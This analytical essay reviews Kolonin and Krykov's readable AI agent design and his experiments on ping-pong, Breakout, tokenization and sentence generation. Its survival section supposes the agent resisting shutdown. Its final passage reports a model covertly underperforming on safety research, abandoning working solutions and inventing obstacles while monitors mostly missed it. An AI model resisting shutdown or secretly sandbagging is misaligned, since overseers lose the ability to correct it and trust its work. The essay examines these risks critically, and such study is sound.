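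A hypothetical care robot has two needs, a charged battery and a comfortable patient. Going to the charger would lower the first need by 0.5, and staying with the patient would lower the second by 0.9. If the battery has a priority of 0.8 and the patient 0.2, going to the charger scores 0.40 and staying scores 0.18, so the robot leaves. If the priorities are swapped, the scores are 0.10 and 0.72, and it stays. The two priorities that determine its choice are easy to read and change.

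The agent compares its recent history with past sequences of states and picks the next state with the best combination of usefulness and probability. In one of the paper's examples, the agent multiplies the two. An agent using this method would choose an outcome worth 3 with a probability of 0.9 over one worth 10 with a probability of 0.1.

The decision system can be neural, symbolic or a hybrid of the two, so somebody could build this psyche around an unreadable network. Kolonin and Krykov suggest a hybrid with transfer in both directions. They rely on work by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whose "tensor logic" can express both neural networks and systems of symbolic logic, and they infer that an agent could convert one kind of model into the other. But converting a network into symbolic form doesn't guarantee that people can read it. They mention graphs with "labeled or unlabeled"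 nodes. The horse rule is readable because someone had already named the hooves, but a network translated into a million unlabeled nodes would be no easier to check than the original.

The agent's memory has four layers:

- a long-term log of everything the agent has experienced;
- the model it has learned from the log, in neural or symbolic form;
- a short-term memory for the current context;
- a focus of attention for what it is observing now.

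Kolonin and Krykov compare these to a language model with a database attached. The database corresponds to the log, the network to the model, the context window to short-term memory, and the user's prompt to the focus of attention. The Russian version has no such scheme.

The log is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In 2020 Kolonin gave the example of a vision system that learns to recognise pedestrians in a city, then gets extra training on cows and dogs, and no longer recognises pedestrians. An agent with a log can go back to its old experiences. The log also has a safety advantage, since investigators could use it like a flight recorder.

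But storage is limited, so Kolonin's designs also include ways to clear it. In the 2026 paper, the agent can discard experiences that are outdated or that it has little trust in. In Kolonin's 2022 architecture, the "Compressor" process removes "occasional and irrelevant" records, and he proposes shrinking the Breakout model by dropping whatever the agent has rarely seen. This saves computing power, which matters to him. However, serious accidents are rare too, so a system that prunes by frequency may lose its only record of a near miss. Developers would have to exempt such events from deletion.

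### Whose survival?

The psyche paper defines intelligence partly by how well an agent minimizes "existential risks". In AI safety, that phrase usually means human extinction or something comparably bad. Kolonin and Krykov use it for anything that could end the system itself or the society it belongs to. The Russian version has the same definition.

The risk is therefore first to the agent, or alternatively to society, and the definition leaves open whether society's members are people or other machines. Injury to an individual counts only if it threatens the agent or the society, so an agent could reduce existential risk in this sense to almost nothing and still run over a pedestrian.

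Kolonin and Krykov model their agent on living things. They describe survival and reproduction as the fundamental problems that human intelligence solves, and they measure the agent's activities in "survival energy", which for a machine is electricity. They have described self-preservation but not yet implemented it. The ping-pong agent they built has four needs, which are reward, avoiding penalties, novelty and predictability.

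If developers built the full design, the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. Many goals create such a reason indirectly, because a machine that is off can't pursue them. In this design, survival would be a goal in itself, and a decision by the operators to shut the agent down permanently would count as a threat it has to minimize.

The authors could answer that developers choose the agent's priorities and could give its survival a very low one, which an inspector could confirm in a readable system. That is an advantage over a network in which nobody knows where to look for a survival motive. But the priorities can change as the agent learns, so the inspector would have to keep checking. A low priority also removes only the direct motive for self-preservation. A care robot that places no value on its own survival but a great deal on its patient's comfort still has a reason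 to keep running as long as the patient needs it.

Concern for society doesn't solve the problem either. The paper divides human needs into levels, from the individual through the family to the nation and civilization, and lets each person rank them differently. An agent that ranked the survival of its society far above everything else might treat a person as a threat, and anyone reading its priorities would see that it was working as designed.

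Survival energy adds a difficulty because Kolonin and Krykov intend it as a "universal currency" for comparing needs. When all needs are measured in the same unit, a large enough gain in one can outweigh any loss in another, so a firm prohibition has to stand outside the calculation. It could go in the design's table of things that can't happen together, which developers may hard-code. Kolonin and Krykov mean the table for physical impossibilities, such as moving left and right at once. A developer could add that a stop command excludes all movement, and anyone could check that the entry was there. But the entry would work only after someone had given the command, so it wouldn't keep the agent from locking the door beforehand.

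## Do the experiments and the progress of language models bear Kolonin out?

Kolonin's experiments mostly test whether a readable system can learn at all. He began with a game far simpler than anything he wants AGI to do. A ball bounces between a wall and a racket, and the agent moves the racket left or right or keeps it still.

### Ping-pong on a small board

In the experiments on his February 2021 slides, Kolonin trained the agent for 50 rounds on a board of 2 by 6 cells and for 1,000 rounds on one of 6 by 8. He published the full results, for four boards from 2 by 4 cells to 8 by 10, as a chapter in that year's AGI conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov (2022).

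Kolonin described the game to the agent in two ways. In one version, the agent received named predicates, such as the horizontal position of the ball. In the other, it received only pixels. The slides show sample rules in both forms. When the ball is at the top centre, the racket ("Rocket") is in the centre and there is no reward, the rule with names is:

BallY(Top) BallX(Center) RocketX(Center) Happy(False) ⇒ Move(Right)

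The same rule in pixels is:

Pixel(0,2) Pixel(4,2) Happy(False) ⇒ Move(Right)

Both rules are symbolic, but a reader has to know that row 4 belongs to the racket to understand the second. Few inspectors could make sense of such rules for a screen with tens of thousands of pixels. In this game, at least, the agent learned about equally well from either description, and the names let it respond faster and use less energy.

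The agent learns by what Kolonin calls global feedback, which gives equal credit to every move since the last reward or penalty. Common methods such as Q-learning instead pass a reward back through the earlier moves one step at a time. Kolonin measured how much of the feedback during training was positive. In the easier version of the game, the reward comes when the racket hits the ball, and in the harder version only when the ball then reaches the far wall. This delay caused a loss of about 10 to 15%, in accuracy according to the slides and in learning speed according to the chapter. With bigger boards and longer delays, Kolonin could no longer get reasonable results. He thought the agent was crediting moves that had little to do with the outcome.

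Penalties caused more trouble. When a miss counted against every move before it, accuracy fell sharply and the agent sometimes could not learn at all. If the agent makes nine sensible moves and then a bad one, the penalty counts against all ten, so the agent also learns to avoid the nine good ones. Letting the agent remember failed sequences and avoid them when it had to guess did help.

Kolonin and Krykov returned to the game in their 2026 paper and varied the weight the agent gave to rewards and to avoiding penalties. With equal weights, learning slowed, and under some conditions the agent never learned to play, because the penalties discouraged it from trying anything new. With more weight on rewards, it learned under every condition. Kolonin and Krykov give no table of scores.

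This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use such an agent where errors are fatal. A missed ball does no harm, so the agent can safely give penalties less weight than rewards. In a hospital, a penalty might stand for a patient's death. An agent that learns reliably only when it discounts penalties would have to learn in a simulation, and somebody would have to change that weighting before deploying it.

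### From ping-pong to Breakout

In May 2026 Kolonin reported a harder test of the Breakout agent whose graph of situations people can read. A scripted player that knew the rules first played 100 games while the system recorded what happened, averaging 553 points out of a possible 864. Using only those records, the agent averaged 544. When Kolonin let it keep learning as it played, it averaged 839 with rewards alone and 787 with rewards and penalties.

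Learning from scratch was much less reliable. Kolonin tried 30 random seeds, numbers that fix a program's chance choices, and the average score over 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30. An expert human player in a 2013 study averaged 31. In some earlier runs, where he neither fixed the seed nor limited game length, scores had risen above 400 after a few hundred games and mostly stayed there.

For the longer tests, Kolonin chose three seeds, including the best and the worst. With a favourable seed, the agent averaged 196 points after 41 million frames of play. DQN, a neural network from 2013, averaged 168 after 50 million, and the more recent MuZero reached the maximum of 864. Kolonin acknowledges that his hand-written routine for finding the ball and paddle may give his agent an unfair advantage, since the networks had to learn from raw pixels. A readable graph can evidently learn to play Breakout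 well if the seed is favourable and a person has already picked out the ball and paddle as the objects that matter.

### Finding words and putting them in order

Kolonin would like software to pick out such objects on its own. In *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning*, Kolonin and Ramesh (2022) tried something similar with text. Their program has to divide a text into words and punctuation marks without a dictionary or language rules. It uses "transition freedom", the number of different characters that can come before or after a given one. In English, almost nothing but "u" follows "q", while nearly any letter can follow a space. The program splits the text where transition freedom is well above average or, in Chinese, where it peaks.

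Kolonin and Ramesh scored the results with F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the program produces wrong pieces or misses right ones.

| Text | Transition freedom | Dictionary method |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| English without spaces | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Russian without spaces | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The test used 100 short texts about personal finance, and the authors chose the settings that did best on those same texts, although each half of the set gave nearly the same result. For English and Russian, the right answers came from a simple program that splits text at spaces and punctuation. The near-perfect scores therefore mean that the method, which starts with no knowledge of the language, learned what spaces and punctuation do. That is a real discovery, but it's much easier than finding words.

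In late 2024 Kolonin suggested that the technique could identify meaningful events in other kinds of data, such as the logs of industrial control systems, and supply the first symbols for a knowledge graph. The scores on text without spaces matter more for this larger plan, because sensor readings have no spaces to mark where one event ends and the next begins.

The year before the tokenization paper, Ramesh and Kolonin (2021) worked on putting words in order in *Natural Language Generation Using Link Grammar for General Conversational Intelligence*. Link Grammar is a dictionary that lists, for each word, the kinds of links it can form with words to its left and right. The program receives a jumbled set of words, tries different orders and keeps those in which the words can link up. A linguist can read and change the dictionary's entries.

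Ramesh and Kolonin first used a dictionary of 42 words that other software had derived from the test material. The program produced the right sentence for all 92 test sentences, and for 62 of them it produced no other. With the full English dictionary of 86,863 word forms, it produced only the right sentence in 8 cases and the right sentence along with others in 57. In the remaining 27 cases it produced more than 25 candidates, which they counted as a failure, so the accuracy was 71%.

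They also reported 100% accuracy on 54 sentences from the novel *Anne's House of Dreams*, but they counted a result as accurate if the right sentence was anywhere on the list of candidates. It was the only candidate just once. The results for the novel have no category for too many candidates, although the lists were much longer.

Grammar alone can't determine which sentence is true. From one set of words, the program produced both "mom wants dad to join the company" and "dad wants mom to join the company". A person could read every entry in the dictionary and find no mistake, because the dictionary doesn't contain the knowledge needed to choose between the two sentences. Ramesh and Kolonin left this problem to later work. Their program scored better than a small neural network of their own on most measures, but much larger networks of the same family now write fluent text on almost any subject.

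None of these experiments measured safety or tested whether people could find and fix errors in a readable model. In the Breakout paper, Kolonin wrote that the graph allows “verification, validation, and adjustment”, but he didn't ask anyone to do this. He could test the claim fairly easily by planting a few harmful links in the graph, asking engineers to find and repair them, and checking how many they find and whether their repairs make the agent play worse elsewhere.

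### Kolonin's claims about language models

While Kolonin tested readable models on small problems, other developers built far more capable opaque ones. In 2021 Kolonin described the largest networks as fast but expensive associative memory. He wrote that by themselves they could not adapt to new conditions without manual tuning or generate new knowledge by building causal models of the world. In late 2024 he listed what language models still lacked.

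Kolonin called hallucination, in which a model that lacks the relevant information produces something plausible and wrong, the main obstacle to widespread adoption. Language models were widely adopted anyway, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). But unreliable answers remain a problem. NPR (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

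Kolonin's remedy was to combine the model with structured knowledge, as the software company Palantir does. Palantir uses knowledge graphs to mark up training data, add relevant facts to a user's question and filter the answers. This could help with voting dates if someone keeps the graph current. Kolonin noted that people still built such graphs by hand.

Kolonin's claim about adaptation was too broad. In 2024 he wrote that learning to adapt to new environments was "out of the question" for ChatGPT, but a model can adapt during a task without learning permanently. He himself pointed out that what a user tells a chatbot stays in a temporary memory and doesn't pass into the model itself. A model can use that memory to work out the rules of a game without any change to its weights, though it may have to start again next time unless something has saved its notes. Lasting changes to the weights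 still come from further training.

Kolonin went too far in writing that fine-tuning a model on a large new dataset means starting from scratch. Developers often continue training from the existing weights, which is how the financial version of BERT in his own 2021 comparison was made. This method can make a network forget older skills, which may be what he had in mind. A model that changes only when its developer retrains it also has a safety advantage, because inspectors can test each version before release.

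Kolonin was right about the direction of costs. In 2023 he estimated that answering a question with a chatbot cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. In 2024 he wrote that training ChatGPT took over a month on a cluster of processors and would take more than 300 years on a single one. Spending on computing has since become enormous. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

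But Kolonin also expected cheaper symbolic methods to free users from foreign cloud services, and downloadable neural models now offer another way to do that. An organization with enough hardware can run one on its own premises. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best downloadable models about three months behind the best closed ones.

Kolonin's Breakout agent needed much less. All the experiments took about six weeks on two laptops, and the agent could learn in real time. This was possible largely because the hand-written routine reduced each picture to two numbers. When Kolonin and Ramesh processed raw Chinese text, their symbolic model filled 32 gigabytes of memory before they could use sequences longer than two characters from the larger collection.

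### Scale, symbols and proofs in Lean

The growing abilities of language models raise the question of whether AI needs symbolic methods. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that larger networks and more data won't be enough. Networks struggle with reasoning that has many parts, can't easily take in expert knowledge, and often fail when conditions differ from those in training. They also work with probabilities, so nothing in a network prevents it from giving an answer that breaks a rule. Belle and Marcus cite 2025 studies by researchers at Apple and Salesforce, in which language models did badly at following exact procedures and at tasks that took several turns.

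They count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof among the successes of neuro-symbolic AI. Its language model proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and Lean, a symbolic proof assistant, checks them. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof supports Kolonin's belief in combining neural and symbolic AI, but it divides the work between them differently. In his vertical design, the symbolic layer decides what to do, whereas AlphaProof's symbolic component, Lean, can only accept or reject what the neural network proposes.

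A defender of scale could therefore claim AlphaProof as well. Lean can reject a bad step, but the ideas come from the network. On this view, networks have become good at finding ideas because developers trained them with more data and computing power, and the 2025 failures that Belle and Marcus cite came from models that newer ones have surpassed. Belle and Marcus also define "neuro-symbolic" very broadly. They include a language model that runs ordinary program code, though they leave open whether this is quite the same as connecting it to a logical solver. By that definition, most leading systems of 2026 are neuro-symbolic, so the term no longer describes an alternative to scaling.

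This reply is more convincing about ability than about guarantees. More training can make errors rarer, while a checker such as Lean can exclude a whole class of them. However, Belle and Marcus consider neuro-symbolic AI probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and they warn that a network may violate rules its developers used to train it. The same could happen in Kolonin's horizontal design when the system transfers a rule from its symbolic half to its neural half.

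Lean also checks only the proof, so mathematicians can accept a theorem without knowing what the network has learned. They still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Engineers could try the same approach with other opaque systems, accepting only outputs that pass a formal check. This requires an exact definition of a right answer, which exists in mathematics but not for doctors deciding which patient to treat first.

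Where no such check exists, Kolonin's complaint about opacity still holds. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when they were described as AI capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this.

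The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI could not find the exact cause of the gap, even with full access to the model and its training records. It discovered the problem by observing and testing the model's behaviour, which does not require a readable model. Not knowing the cause makes it harder to be sure that a repair has worked or to predict where else the model will behave this way. Kolonin's Breakout agent would let an engineer look up the experiences behind a bad move, but nobody has built a system that is this easy to read and can also do research.
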